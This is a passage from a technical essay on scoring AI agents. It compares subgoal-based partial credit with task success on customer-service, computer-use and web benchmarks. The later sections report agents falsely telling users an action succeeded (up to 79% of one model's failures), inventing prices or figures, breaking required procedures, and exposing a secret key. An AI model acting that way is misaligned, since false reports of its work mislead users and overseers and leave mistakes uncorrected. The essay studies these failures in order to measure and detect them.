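| 4 | Two always pass, one passes in three of five runs | 0.52 | 0.0096 |

The variance between judge runs averages 0.0024 and the variance between trials is 0.0067, so nearly three quarters of the total comes from differences between trials. The user simulator may cause some of those differences.

The averages don't show which subgoals failed. Trials 1 and 2 have the same progress, but they could have missed different subgoals, so someone looking for a cause still has to compare the individual verdicts.

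### Two payment errors in one airline task

Chong and colleagues apply this to sample 14, the airline task with reservation K1NW8N. In the 17 trials where GPT-4o mini's progress was 0.6 or 0.4, the judge's runs agreed completely, so an inconsistent judge can't explain the low scores. The main problem was that the agent didn't cancel the reservation.

In trial 6, the missed cancellation also made the final payment wrong.

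In trial 18, by contrast, the agent invented a price of $2,613, which was more than the flights cost. Because of this figure it never called the booking tool, and three further errors followed. The judge's runs also disagreed noticeably.

Both trials contain a payment error, but the errors have different causes. TED's clustering prompt bases its titles on the subgoals, so it could easily put the two errors under one heading such as "incorrect payment". A developer who saw that heading might tell the agent to take prices only from search results, which could help in trial 18 but would do nothing about the missed cancellation in trial 6.

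TED found four errors in this task and lists them side by side. A reader has to read the trajectory to see that correcting the invented price might have prevented the three errors that followed it.

### Agreement with human labels

To validate the labels, people read the trajectories and subgoals, named the errors themselves and then decided whether TED's labels meant the same thing. The table gives the share of subgoals on which they disagreed with TED:

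| Agent | τ²-bench airline | ToolSandbox |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 22% of 37 | 23% of 40 |
| GPT-4o | 19% of 27 | 9% of 32 |
| GPT-4o mini | 23% of 30 | 6% of 35 |

The percentages seem to be shares of all the subgoals in each sample, including those the agent met. If a met subgoal with no label counts as agreement, the labels on failed subgoals are less accurate than the table suggests. For example, a 22% disagreement rate on 37 subgoals is eight disagreements. If the agent had failed 12 of the 37 and all eight disagreements were among those 12, two thirds of the error labels would be wrong.

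The annotators also judged for themselves whether TED's wording was close enough to their own, so they may have been generous in counting matches. These labels seem good enough to suggest where to look first, but a developer should read a few of the trajectories behind a common label before acting on it.

### Putting the labels in the agent's prompt

If the labels identify real weaknesses, telling the agent about them should help. Chong and colleagues tested this on ToolSandbox and on five τ²-bench airline tasks with low progress, including sample 14. They tried four kinds of warning. The table shows how each one changed GPT-4.1's best AUC (the area under the progress curve) on the airline tasks:

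| Addition to the prompt | Expert user | Vague user |
|---|---|---|
| TED's labels, unedited | +0.02 | −0.06 |
| Notes that people wrote from TED's labels | +0.02 | +0.08 |
| A checklist of generic tool-calling errors | +0.03 | −0.06 |
| The same checklist method with TED's labels | −0.01 | +0.04 |

The 0.08 gain in AUC was the largest in the test. The largest gain in progress per turn was 0.10, for GPT-4.1 on ToolSandbox with the human-written notes. Most measures improved on ToolSandbox under all four methods, but results on the airline tasks were mixed.

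Comparing the two checklists is the most informative because only the content of the warnings changes. With GPT-4o mini and an expert user, the generic checklist lowered AUC on the airline tasks by 0.04, while TED's labels raised it by 0.03. For GPT-4.1, Chong and colleagues found no clear trend across the measures.

The human-written notes did better than the raw labels in more of the setups, but the people who wrote them did some of the diagnosis themselves. One note tells the agent to check all the requirements for changing a flight before calling the tool, and to ask the user if it is unsure. A label doesn't include a procedure like this for avoiding the error. None of these differences is strong evidence, because there were only five airline tasks and the scores came from the best of 20 trials.

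### Labels assigned by rule

If the evaluator already has exact checks, fixed rules can replace the model's reading of an explanation. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Ideal Instruction*, built RUT-Bench, which has 1,638 test cases and includes difficult users who leave out details, ask for options that don't exist or change their minds. After each attempt, the evaluator compares the database with its starting state and checks which tools the agent called and in what order. Each failed attempt then gets the first label whose condition holds:

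| Order | Label | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unauthorized tool invocation | The agent called a forbidden tool |
| 2 | Premature termination | A required change is missing, and the agent made no changes at all |
| 3 | Partial completion | A required change is missing, but the agent made at least one other change |
| 4 | Incorrect tool sequence | The agent broke a rule about order or missed a required look-up |
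| 5 | Erroneous parameter assignment | The agent made the right calls in the right order but wrote a wrong value |

Under these rules, the agent that transferred Mei to a human without doing anything would probably get "premature termination", and the one that chose a gift card would get "erroneous parameter assignment". A third agent that skips a required look-up and also refunds a gift card would get "incorrect tool sequence" because that rule comes first, so the counts would omit the payment mistake.

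Incorrect tool sequence was the most common label for all four models that Yang, Xu and colleagues examined. They attribute this to overconfidence, since agents often change records before looking up what they need. But the label also applies when an agent uses an equivalent look-up tool that the answer key doesn't accept. The benchmark also treats some tools whose names begin with "get" or "search" as tools that change records, so calling one too early breaks the rule about order. Some of these labels may therefore reflect an overly strict key rather than a mistake by the agent.

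Yang, Xu and colleagues have a language model apply the five conditions, although a short program could test them all. The model also gives a written reason, which is useful, but it can misapply a rule that code would always apply correctly. The last label is the prompt's default for failed attempts, so that category can also include attempts that failed for no recorded reason.

*MobileWeave* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) derives its labels more directly from subgoals. The agents operate a simulated phone through its screen. One example task is to find a meeting's name and remarks, create a note with the name as its title and the remarks as its text, and pin that note. Each task is generated from a small program, so the evaluator knows which value each step should receive and which object it should act on. The evaluator uses the subgoal checks, these reference values and a log of the pages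 the agent visited to assign one label to each failed run. Pinning an older note is an "object-binding error", and copying the wrong text into the new note is a "value-transfer error".

He and colleagues used the labels to study a puzzling set of 42 tasks. A model trained only on single-function tasks could reliably complete every part of these tasks separately, but it succeeded in only 9.2% of runs when the parts were combined. They then trained it further on tasks with several goals. In one version the goals were independent, and in the other, later goals depended on the results of earlier ones. Each model attempted each of the 42 tasks eight times:

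| | Single functions only | With independent goals | With linked goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 9.2% | 40.8% | 60.1% |
| Subgoal omission | 60 | 12 | 13 |
| Object-binding error | 75 | 60 | 30 |
| Value-transfer error | 38 | 33 | 20 |
| Finished one subgoal but never reached the next | 126 | 86 | 69 |

Both kinds of training raised the success rate, but the labels show that they helped in different ways. Practice with several goals was enough to stop the model from leaving out subgoals, but the model got better at choosing the right object mainly when the goals were linked. From the success rates alone, a developer might have concluded that linking the goals only made the same training more effective.

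Most answer keys contain only the final values, so for a customer-service benchmark someone would have to record these links by hand. One such link is that the item number in Mei's return has to come from her order.

### Labels on individual steps

Annotators can also label the steps of a trajectory directly, without a list of subgoals. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) contains 148 trajectories of agents answering research questions from the GAIA benchmark or fixing software bugs from SWE-bench. Four annotators marked 841 errors, an average of 5.7 per trajectory, and recorded each error's category, location, evidence and impact. The categories range from invented tool results to repeated calls and rate limits. An evaluator has to find the same errors, and the best model in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got both the step and the category right only 11% of the time.

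In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models. They compared GPT-5.4 reading a whole trajectory at once with GPT-5.4 inside their own framework, which examines each step separately and also rates the whole trajectory. They work for Deepchecks, which sells evaluation software.

| Method | Trajectories | Right step | Right step and category |
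|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole trajectory at once | GAIA | 29.2% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5.4, step by step | GAIA | 82.3% | 61.6% |
| GPT-5.4, whole trajectory at once | SWE-bench | 7.0% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.4, step by step | SWE-bench | 86.0% | 63.8% |

The model is the same in every row, so the large gap must come from the method, but better reasoning about errors may not explain all of it. About 29% of the steps in TRAIL contain an error, so an evaluator that picked steps at random would be right about 29% of the time. The 7% score is well below that, possibly because the model has to report each step by a long identifier. In the step-by-step method, the software keeps track of which step the model is reading, so the model doesn't have to report the identifier.

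These percentages are also shares of the errors that the evaluator reported, so an evaluator that reported only the most obvious errors could score well while missing many others. The figures also may not apply to tasks like Mei's, because TRAIL has no conversations with customers.

Some errors show up only in a step-by-step check or only in an overall rating of the trajectory. In one GAIA trajectory, an agent had to find two numbers in a video and eventually made them up. The step-by-step check caught a badly formatted tool call that the overall rating missed. The overall rating showed that the agent's searches had returned nothing relevant and that it kept repeating failed attempts, which no single step revealed.

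### Root errors and their consequences

With more than five errors in an average trajectory, a developer needs to know which ones caused the failure. In *From Anomalies to Failures*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) map these causes in a causal error graph, which separates harmless anomalies (such as a repeated call) from errors that contributed to the outcome and from the final failure. Each error is attached to a step and labelled as a root error, a propagated error that follows from an earlier one, or an error that amplifies another. Arrows connect the errors to each other and to the failure. In trial 18 of the airline task, the invented price would be the root, with arrows leading from it to the missing booking and the other errors.

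The graphs cover 100 failed trajectories, 36 of them from τ²-bench. AI agents drafted and criticised the reference graphs over several rounds, and Yang, Wang and colleagues kept only the trajectories on which two of those agents finally agreed. Eight human experts then made their own graphs for the same trajectories. The human and AI graphs scored 71.5 out of 100 for agreement on a lenient scale that accepts similar descriptions.

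The best diagnostic system, which runs on Claude Opus 4.7, scored 51.6 against the AI reference on the same scale. It scored 20.5 under exact matching, which requires an error to have the right step and the right mechanism. Its exact score for the arrows between errors was only 2.0, partly because an arrow can't match unless the errors at both ends do. Still, the arrows distinguish a graph from a list, and no system tested could reproduce them reliably. Claude Opus 4.7 also drafted the reference graphs and took part in the criticism, which may have favoured the systems based on it.

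Yang, Wang and colleagues also tested whether a diagnosis helps an agent to try again. On the 36 failed τ²-bench tasks, the success rates on the new attempt were:

| Hint given to the agent | Success on the new attempt |
|---|---|
| A generic note to try again | 77.8% |
| A description of the final failure | 91.7% |
| The causal errors | 80.6% |
| Only the errors most worth fixing | 83.3% |

TED's repair test lacks a control like the generic note for most of its methods, and here that note accounts for most of the recovery. More than three quarters of these failures disappeared without any diagnosis, so many labels taken from a single failed trial probably describe mistakes that the agent wouldn't repeat. It makes sense to label errors only after several trials and to concentrate on those that recur. Describing the final failure helped more than listing its causes (91.7% against 80.6%), but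 the difference is only four tasks.

A simpler way to find root errors is to use the order of the subgoals. If a subgoal depends on an earlier one that the agent missed, the evaluator can mark the later one as "blocked" instead of failed and assign an error label only to the earlier one. ToolSandbox's arrows between milestones already record many of these dependencies. In its text-message scenario, an agent that never turns on the cellular service can't send the message, so the missing message doesn't need its own label.

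However, an agent might have failed a blocked subgoal even if it had been able to attempt it. If an agent never reaches the point of booking a flight, its run provides no evidence about whether it can book one.

### Restarting from a checkpoint

To get that evidence, an evaluator can complete the earlier stages for the agent and start it from there. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, propose this as a way to find out whether long tasks are harder for agents than their separate parts would suggest. For each stage $i$, they define the conditional success rate:

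$$q_i = \Pr(\text{stage } i \text{ succeeds} \mid \text{all earlier stages are complete, checkpoint } I)$$

The checkpoint $I$ specifies the state of the environment, the history the agent can see, any extra information it receives and its budget. If the stages form a single path, the expected success rate for the whole task is the product of the stages' success rates. For example, an agent with rates of 0.9 and 0.8 on two stages should complete both 72% of the time.

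An airline task could have three stages: cancelling the old reservation, booking the new flights and telling the customer the correct total. Suppose that in 20 ordinary trials, the agent cancels the reservation six times, books the right flights in five of those six and gives the right total in all five. The simple pass rates are 30%, 25% and 25%, so the agent looks bad at everything. The evaluator then runs 20 trials from a checkpoint where the reservation is already cancelled, and 20 more from one where the flights are also booked:

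| Stage | Pass rate in ordinary trials | Success rate from the checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the reservation | 30% | 30% |
| Book the flights | 25% | 90% |
| Give the correct total | 25% | 95% |

The agent can book flights and add up prices, so the developer should work on the cancellation. The expected success rate is $0.3 \times 0.9 \times 0.95 = 0.26$, close to the 0.25 from the ordinary trials.

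Now suppose that the agent had booked the right flights in only two of the six trials in which it cancelled the reservation, and gave the right total in both. Ordinary success would be 0.10, well below the expected 0.26. Peng and colleagues measure this gap with the "horizon residual", which is the logarithm of the ratio between the two rates. It also splits into one term for each stage:

$$\Gamma = \ln\frac{P_{\text{expected}}}{P_{\text{observed}}} = \sum_i \ln\frac{q_i}{r_i}$$

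Here $r_i$ is the success rate for stage $i$ in ordinary trials where the agent completed all earlier stages itself. For the booking, $r_2$ is 2/6 and the term is $\ln(0.9/0.33) = 0.99$. The other two terms are 0 and −0.05, so the total is 0.94, and almost all of it comes from the booking stage.

This result would mean that the agent books well after someone else has cancelled the reservation but badly after cancelling it itself. The term shows where the problem appears, but the cause may lie earlier. For example, the agent may have misunderstood the customer's dates in its second message, with no effect until it chose a flight. The estimate of $r_2$ is also based on only six trials, because few attempts got that far.

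*ChainSWE* (2026) makes a similar comparison for programming. Its agents fix a series of bugs in the same code. In one mode, the evaluator resets the code before each bug and applies the correct fixes for all the earlier ones. In another, the agent continues from its own changes. Peng and colleagues report an average success rate per bug of 58.9% in the first mode and 36.5% in the second. Of 663 failures on later bugs in the second mode, 318 (48%) were on bugs that the same systems fixed when they started from correct code. Earlier work may therefore have caused nearly half of the later failures. The true share could be lower, because an agent that fixes a bug once may fail on it the next time by chance.

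Customer-service tasks are harder to restart partway through than programming tasks. The evaluator can produce the right database by running the first few reference actions, but the agent also needs a conversation that explains those changes. A new conversation in which the customer mentions that the old reservation is already cancelled would give the agent information it should have worked out for itself. In sample 14, working that out was the hardest part of the task. The evaluator could instead copy the opening of a successful trial, but some tasks have no successful trials, and another agent's messages may make this agent behave differently than its own would.

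The turn budget can also distort the comparison. In the ToolSandbox attempt, GPT-4o used so many turns on the phone's settings that it ran out before finishing. A restart with a full set of turns would probably make the last stage look easy. Peng and colleagues recommend testing both a fixed budget for each stage and a total budget that matches the ordinary trials.

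## What subgoal scores show that task success does not, and the reverse

Partial credit takes more work than an end-state check because someone has to write the subgoals and a program or judge has to check each one. The case for this extra work rests on three premises: that partial credit distinguishes between agents when task success cannot, that it matches what people mean by progress, and that it changes our conclusions about which agent is better.

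### Agents that rarely finish a task

Most language models failed almost every task in AgentBoard when Ma and colleagues published it in 2024. Llama2-13b had an average success rate of 2.1%, and Mistral-7b had 3.9%. Their progress scores were 18.9% and 24.6%, and Ma and colleagues took this wider gap as a sign that Mistral-7b was generally the better agent.

A wider gap isn't enough on its own, because the score could also be noisier. What matters is the size of the gap relative to its standard error. If agents A and B each attempt $n$ tasks once, this is:

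$$z = \frac{|\bar{x}_A - \bar{x}_B|}{\sqrt{(s_A^2 + s_B^2)/n}}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is an agent's average score and $s^2$ is the variance of its scores across tasks. Scores between 0 and 1 with an average of $\mu$ have a variance of at most $\mu(1-\mu)$, which they reach only if every score is 0 or 1. Partial credit is therefore usually less noisy than task success with the same average.

For the two models above, $z$ is about 2.4 for success and at least 3.1 for progress. Progress therefore separates the models better, although both metrics rank them in the same order. The $z$ values are rough because the calculation treats AgentBoard's averages as covering all 1,013 environments equally, when they are averages over nine kinds of task.

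The benefit of subgoal scores is clearest when nearly every model has a success rate of 0. Of the 19 models tested on AgentBoard's text adventures, 13 finished none of them, but their progress scores ranged from 0 to 20.4%. Measuring progress after each step also showed when agents got stuck. Most open-weight models stopped advancing after about six steps, while GPT-4 kept advancing for 30 steps in the household chores and planning games.

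In the online-shopping tasks, task success was more informative than progress. GPT-4 and Lemur-70b had similar progress scores (76.5% and 71.8%), but GPT-4 succeeded 39.0% of the time and Lemur-70b 11.6%. Progress depends on how closely the agent's choice matches the request, so an agent can probably get a high progress score for a product that is nearly right.

The two scores can also rank agents differently. CodeLlama-34b made more progress than CodeLlama-13b (30.0% against 25.8%) but succeeded less often (7.6% against 10.0%). Ma and colleagues attribute this to the larger model often failing to issue the "finish" action in tool-using tasks. They consider the progress score's lower sensitivity to such quirks an advantage. That makes sense for studying what a model can do, but anyone deploying CodeLlama-34b would first have to fix the missing action.

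### Newer agents and longer tasks

Two benchmarks provide both scores for much stronger agents. *OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) has 108 computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim with evidence from emails, a bank's website and an earlier report. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, and each task has 27 checkpoints on average. *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 300 tasks in 20 web applications. Its tasks have far fewer criteria, about 2.6 each in one sample, and a criterion automatically fails if one it depends on has failed.

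It helps to split average progress into the part that comes from completed tasks and the part that comes from failed ones:

$$\bar{p} = S + (1 - S)\,\bar{p}_{\text{fail}}$$

$S$ is the success rate, and $\bar{p}_{\text{fail}}$ is the average progress in failed attempts. The last column of the table follows from this formula:

| Agent | Success | Average progress | Progress in failed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
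| **OSWorld 2.0, June 2026** | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.8, several actions per step | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, one action per step | 18.5% | 49.3% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, several actions per step | 18.2% | 48.9% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one action per step | 13.9% | 49.1% | 41% |
| GPT-5.5, several actions per step | 13.0% | 49.5% | 42% |
| MiniMax M3, one action per step | 4.6% | 22.3% | 19% |
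| **WebArena-Pro, November 2026** | | | |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62.3% | 75.0% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62.3% | 73.5% | 30% |
| Kimi 3.1 Pro | 60.7% | 73.8% | 33% |

In OSWorld 2.0, four configurations have almost the same progress (48.9% to 49.5%), but their success rates range from 13.0% to 18.5%. OSWorld 2.0 concludes that all strong agents can easily make partial progress, and that Claude's advantage is in finishing. This is plausible, but the difference between 13.0% and 18.5% is only six tasks out of 108 ($z = 1.1$). The success rates suggest a difference that progress doesn't show, but confirming it would take more trials.

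The developers also write that "Extra inference buys partial credit, not completion", but their figures seem to suggest the opposite. The best Claude Opus 4.8 configuration used about six times as many output tokens as GPT-5.5. Claude's progress was about 10% higher, and its success rate was more than 50% higher. These are different models, so the extra tokens may not explain the gains.

Partial scores become more useful again on the longest tasks. In *OSWORLD 2.0*'s comparison by task length, no model completed a task that would take a person more than 163 minutes, but partial scores stayed high.

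In WebArena-Pro, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 have the same success rate. On progress, Sol leads by 1.5 points and Kimi 3.1 Pro moves slightly above Opus 5.5. If we treat the runs as independent, the standard error of such a difference is about 3 points, so Sol's lead is too small to separate it from Opus 5.5. The judge adds more uncertainty, since its agreement with human labels ranged from 83.1% to 96.9% across the six agents Kerboua and colleagues checked.

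Task success and average progress rank the 13 configurations in WebArena-Pro nearly the same way, with no agent moving more than two places. This is partly because completed tasks also count toward average progress. They account for 62.3 of GPT-6.1 Sol's 75.0 progress points, but only about 2 of Llama2-13b's 18.9 in AgentBoard. Average progress therefore adds less information beyond task success as agents improve.

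The distribution of progress can still be informative when the average isn't. In WebArena-Pro, the five strongest configurations failed 633 times, earning some credit in 375 of those attempts and none in the other 258. In OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 scored 0 on 19% of tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 on 31%, although their success rates and average progress were similar. Assuming these figures come from the runs in the table, Opus 4.7 averaged about 71% on tasks where it scored above 0, compared with 61% for GPT-5.5. A developer would want to find out why Opus 4.7 made no progress on so many tasks and why GPT-5.5 left so many partly finished.

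These two models' average partial scores also differ by type of task. On tasks that need visual and spatial precision, GPT-5.5 averaged 51.2 and Opus 4.7 averaged 43.9. On tasks where the agent should stop and ask the user something, Opus 4.7 averaged 52.0 and GPT-5.5 averaged 43.1, though there are only six of those tasks.

### Human ratings of progress

AgentBoard's correlation of more than 0.95 between progress scores and human ratings is weaker support for the second premise than it appears. The raters, who scored each trajectory in steps of 25%, had helped design the benchmark, so they knew how the tasks divided into subgoals and may have counted the same steps as the program. AgentBoard also doesn't compare progress with any other score, so we can't tell how much closer progress is to human opinion than task success would be.

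*PSPA-BENCH* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to such a comparison. Its agents operate smartphone apps for users with different habits, who may want the same task done in different ways. Each task is a graph of small instructions with several valid routes through it. The evaluator finds the route that best fits what the agent did and calculates the share of that route's instructions that the agent completed.

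For the comparison, an agent called M3A attempted 25 tasks, and outside annotators rated how much of each task it had completed:

| Score | Correlation with ratings | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of instructions completed on the best-fitting route | 0.95 | 0.005 | 0.07 |
| Share of actions completed on one fixed route | 0.47 | 0.062 | 0.25 |

The typical error is the square root of the mean squared error. The large difference is good evidence that a partial score should accept alternative routes. A score tied to one reference path can be off by a quarter of the scale, so it is a poor measure of how far an agent got.

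The study is less informative about task success. Nie and colleagues note that success can only be 0 or 1, but they don't report its correlation with the ratings. They also asked annotators for a completion ratio, which is nearly the same quantity as the winning score, so a different question might have produced different answers. An annotator could reasonably say the agent that refunded Mei Davis to a gift card did three quarters of the job, while Mei might say it got her refund wrong. Neither study examined whether the user would have found the partial result useful.

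### Does partial credit change the ranking?

Chong and colleagues compared TED's results with those from the original scoring of τ²-bench and ToolSandbox, using the same tasks and the same number of trials. Several models changed places. The clearest case is GPT-4o mini and Mistral Nemo on the easy airline tasks. The table shows the share of tasks that each agent completed at least once in 20 trials:

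| Setup | GPT-4o mini | Mistral Nemo |
|---|---|---|
| Original τ²-bench user and checks | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| TED with an expert user | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| TED with a vague user | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Partial credit can't explain the change in order, because every score in the table is all-or-nothing. Other differences between the first row and the second could explain it. TED uses a different user simulator, and it has a GPT-4.1 judge check grading notes instead of running τ²-bench's standard checks in code.

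The second and third rows differ only in the simulated user's expertise, yet the order changed back. The expert user gives complete and precise information, while the vague user leaves out details until the agent asks. Mistral Nemo seems to depend on getting the details without having to ask.

The numbers are also coarse. Every value is a multiple of 0.2, which suggests that there are only five easy tasks and that a difference of 0.2 is a single task. The effect of the setup is clearer on the full set of 21 airline tasks, where Mistral Nemo completed 43% of the tasks at least once under the original scoring, 86% with TED's expert user and 38% with the vague one.

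The ToolSandbox comparison has a different problem, because ToolSandbox's score already gives partial credit for milestones. On that score, the best score from eight trials, averaged over the scenarios, was 0.90 for GPT-4o mini and 0.87 for Mistral Nemo. With TED's vague user, Mistral Nemo completed 92% of the scenarios at least once and GPT-4o mini 84%, a difference of three scenarios out of 37. With the expert user, GPT-4o mini was ahead again. The ranking therefore reversed with the vague user when an all-or-nothing score replaced partial credit, but the user and judge also changed.

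TED's own tables allow a fairer test, because the same judge and trials produce both best progress and pass@k. We can compare models on the two scores for a given user and set of tasks. The full airline set, the retail set and ToolSandbox, each with both types of user, give 80 pairs of models. The two scores rank only one pair in opposite orders. On ToolSandbox with the expert user, GPT-4.1 had slightly higher best progress than GPT-5 (0.98 against 0.97), but GPT-5 completed more scenarios (0.95 against 0.92). Many of the other pairs are tied on one of the scores, but the tables give little sign that partial credit by itself changes which model ranks higher.

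The user simulator has a larger effect, which depends on the model playing the user even when the instructions stay the same. The GPT-4.1 agent's best AUC on the airline tasks was 0.68 when GPT-4.1 played the vague user and 0.83 when GPT-5 did. Chong and colleagues suggest that a stronger model behaves more like an expert even when prompted to be vague. The simulator also left out or violated instructions in one of 16 manually checked conversations with the expert user and two of 16 with the vague user.

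### When most of the task isn't enough

A user usually needs the whole task done, so nearly complete work can be worthless. In one WebArena-Pro task, Kimi 3.1 Pro gathered order and contact details from two applications and filled in a sales order in a third. It reached the 50-step limit before saving the order, and the final screenshot showed "Not Saved".

Partial work can also be worse than none. In another task, Gemini 3.1 Pro was supposed to email Leon Green a question about the weekend, but it sent the right question to the wrong address. Kerboua and colleagues report that it passed the criterion for the content and failed the one for the recipient. If these criteria are separate, the agent earned more credit for emailing the wrong person than it would have for sending nothing.

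*OSWORLD 2.0* has similar examples. In a purchasing task, GPT-5.5 edited a spreadsheet's underlying file and overwrote a protected row when it should have added new purchases below. In another case, an agent uploaded a project as requested but exposed a secret access key stored in one of the files. The benchmark checks for such side effects separately on some tasks.

The value of partial work depends on what it takes to finish it. Suppose a person needs $C$ minutes to do a task from scratch and $c$ minutes to check, correct and complete what the agent left behind. The agent's work saves time only if

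$$c < C$$

The unsaved sales order fails this test if the details are lost, because someone has to discover that the order is missing and then redo the whole task. In Mei's task, the agent that refunded a gift card scored 0.75, but an employee may have to reverse that refund before issuing the right one. The agent that immediately transferred her to a human scored 0 but left nothing to undo, so a company could reasonably prefer it.

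A high average can also hide tasks that an agent never completes. In TED's retail tests with the vague user, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o had nearly equal best progress, at 0.98 and 0.99, but their pass@k was 0.88 and 0.96. With 25 tasks, this means that GPT-4o mini failed three tasks in all 20 trials, while GPT-4o failed one. For GPT-4o mini's average to be 0.98, its best attempts at those three tasks must have met about 83% of the subgoals on average, perhaps five out of six.

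Chong and colleagues cite this result as a reason to use finer measures. But the finer measures were almost identical for the two models, and mean progress was slightly higher for GPT-4o mini (0.76 against 0.75). The difference appeared in the all-or-nothing score. The individual verdicts would show which subgoal was missing in each of the three tasks.

The same applies to an agent that does everything else well but never asks the customer to confirm. Its success rate of 0 shows that something is seriously wrong, and the verdict on the confirmation subgoal identifies the missing step.

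### What neither score records

Neither score takes account of what the agent tells the user about its own failure. Advani sorted the 1,730 failed τ²-bench attempts by the agent's last message:

| Last message | Attempts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that the agent completed the action | 616 | 36% |
| Admits failure, hands over to a human or asks to proceed | 753 | 44% |
| Unclear | 361 | 21% |

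Task success is 0 for all of these attempts, and progress depends only on which subgoals the agent met. Suppose two agents refund Mei to a gift card. One tells her the money is going to her credit card, while the other tells her it used the gift card and asks whether that's all right. Both score 0.75 on progress, but only the second has given her a chance to correct the mistake. A false claim may also be harder to notice when most of the task is done, because the user finds everything else in order.

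The share of failures with a false claim ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Advani found that Qwen3-Max-Thinking's reasoning contained arguments for why the action should have worked rather than checks that it had.

These categories come from Advani's phrase search, which matched human labels on 91.5% of a sample of 200. Besides honest admissions, the second category includes messages such as "shall I proceed?", after which the conversation ended.

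An agent can also complete a task while violating the required procedure, and a task success score doesn't show this. Advani cites work by Cao and colleagues, who found procedural violations in 27% to 78% of the attempts that τ-bench counted as successes. Subgoal scoring can detect such violations, but only if the list of subgoals includes the procedure.

A live service usually has no answer key, so a company can't calculate either score. Advani trained a simple text classifier to find false claims of success. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of conversations, it caught 72% of the false claims, compared with 13% for the best language-model judge. Half of the flagged conversations were false alarms, so people would have to check each flagged conversation. The classifier also did much worse when trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, so a company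 would need to label some of its own conversations first.

### Release, comparison and repair

The right score depends on the decision someone has to make:

| Question | Main measure | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Is the agent ready to work alone? | Task success, and pass^k if it must be consistent | Harmful changes, broken procedures and false claims of success |
| Which of two agents is better? | Task success, or progress if both almost always fail | An error range, and the share of attempts that score 0 |
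| What should a developer fix? | The pass rate of each subgoal over repeated trials | Whether the agent reached the subgoal at all |

In a release decision, high progress shouldn't make up for low success, because the customer can't use the part of the task the agent left undone. The exception is an agent whose work a person always reviews and finishes. Its partial work can be valuable, but the time it saves that person measures that value more directly than the share of subgoals met.

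Comparisons between agents should use the same tasks, user simulator, subgoals and judge. With 300 tasks and success rates near 62%, the standard error of the difference between two independent runs is about 4 points. Comparing the agents task by task usually reduces this error, but a gap of one or two points still wouldn't show which is better. If progress and success give different results, $\bar{p}_{\text{fail}}$ shows whether one agent is just getting further in tasks it doesn't finish.

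Average task success and average subgoal scores are both too coarse to show what needs fixing in an agent. Even a single subgoal's pass rate can be low only because the agent rarely gets that far. *OSWORLD 2.0* addresses this by labelling how each attempt fared against a particular difficulty, such as a rule that changes partway through the task. An attempt is "handled" if the agent reached the difficulty and dealt with it, "blocked" if the agent failed because of it, and "untested" if the agent never got there, failed for another reason or found a way around it. Only blocked attempts are direct evidence of a weakness in that area.

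TED's repair test had mixed results on the airline tasks, so a developer can't assume that a plausible diagnosis will lead to a working fix. It makes sense to check first whether the targeted subgoal passes more often after the change, and then whether the agent completes more tasks. If only the subgoal's pass rate improves, the agent is probably still failing another requirement.
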